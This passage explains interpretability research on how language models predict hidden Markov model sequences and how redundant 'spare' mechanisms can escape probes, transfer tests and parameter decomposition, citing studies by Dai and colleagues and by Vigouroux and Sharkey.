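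Researchers also need to change the conditions, as a study of hidden Markov models shows. A hidden Markov model is a process that moves between unseen states and produces a visible symbol at each step. For example, a friend might be well or ill for days at a time, while you see only their short daily messages. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave 12 language models sequences from 75 such processes and had them predict the next symbol. The predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the sequences got longer, but no standard algorithm matched the models' predictions in every case.

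Dai and colleagues then examined one model, Qwen-3-1.7B, in two regimes. In the first, the hidden state changes slowly and the symbols are noisy, so a good predictor has to combine many of them. In the second, the latest symbol almost reveals the state. The bigram method predicts the next symbol from the latest one alone. Using probes, Dai and colleagues could decode the bigram's prediction from the model's activations in both regimes. Swapping this prediction between sequences had almost no effect on the model's output in the first regime, but in the second it changed the output nearly as effectively as swapping the best possible estimate of the hidden state.

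Dai and colleagues concluded that the model uses different representations in different regimes. If so, it has distinct methods for one task, and the input determines which one matters. Their results also show that a part can contain the right information without contributing to the output. In the first three layers, under the first regime, probes could recover a good estimate of the hidden state, but even replacing the entire activation at that position did not steer the output. Counting every readable copy of a quantity as a spare would therefore overestimate the redundancy.

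A single method that adjusts its weights to the sequence could also explain the results of Dai and colleagues, which weakens the evidence for two methods. Of the methods they tested, swapping a prediction from a weighted combination of the last four symbols worked best across both regimes. A bigram is the special case that puts all the weight on the latest symbol. In the second regime, the candidate methods make nearly the same predictions, so swapping any of them should work, whichever one the model uses. A better test would use sequences from the second regime on which the bigram and the longer combination make different predictions.

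Transfer tests have a similar weakness, because two heuristics that both work in every condition tested would transfer just as well as copies would. The tests therefore need to include conditions in which the cue behind one heuristic fails. Bayat Makou and colleagues could use a transfer test to tell two rules apart in small models because they knew where each rule applied.

Researchers may be able to find such conditions without guessing. Bayat Makou and colleagues mention work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the indirect object task and found that the circuits fell into families. Testing whether edges transfer between these families would show whether the families differ in method or only in appearance.

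### Short explanations can leave out the spares

The search for a short generating rule has a different weakness, which is that it can hide redundancy. *Parameter decomposition* splits a network's weights into simple pieces and looks for the fewest active pieces that reproduce the network's output on each input. If two mechanisms do the same job and one is enough to reproduce the output, minimizing the number of active pieces favors leaving the other out.

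To see whether this happens, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, trained a small model with two attention layers to copy a number from its prompt. During training, they dropped each layer's output 40% of the time, but never both at once, so each layer had to learn to copy the number alone. Their decomposition of the finished model missed many of the pieces in those layers.

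They also proposed a way to detect a spare missing from the explanation. The researcher removes the same piece from the full network and from a reduced version that contains only the pieces in the explanation. If a spare exists outside the explanation, it can compensate only in the full network, so the damage should be greater in the reduced version.

This comparison is reliable only if removing a piece does almost no damage to the full network and clearly measurable damage to the reduced one. Otherwise, the full network may behave so differently after the removal that the two figures aren't comparable. Only a small fraction of the pieces meet both conditions. A piece whose spare compensates only partly would fail the first, and self-repair in language models is usually partial.

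Vigouroux and Sharkey tried the test on two decompositions of language models. The first, of how a model completes two common lines of Python code, seemed to include everything relevant. The second, of how a model predicts CSS (the code that sets the appearance of web pages), showed preliminary signs of leaving out spares. The test doesn't show whether a missing spare is a copy or a different heuristic, since either could compensate.

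The same problem could affect the search for a generating rule in Othello-GPT. A program that finds legal moves could predict the model's moves well while leaving out every additional heuristic that usually gives the same result, such as the neurons that respond to the move number.
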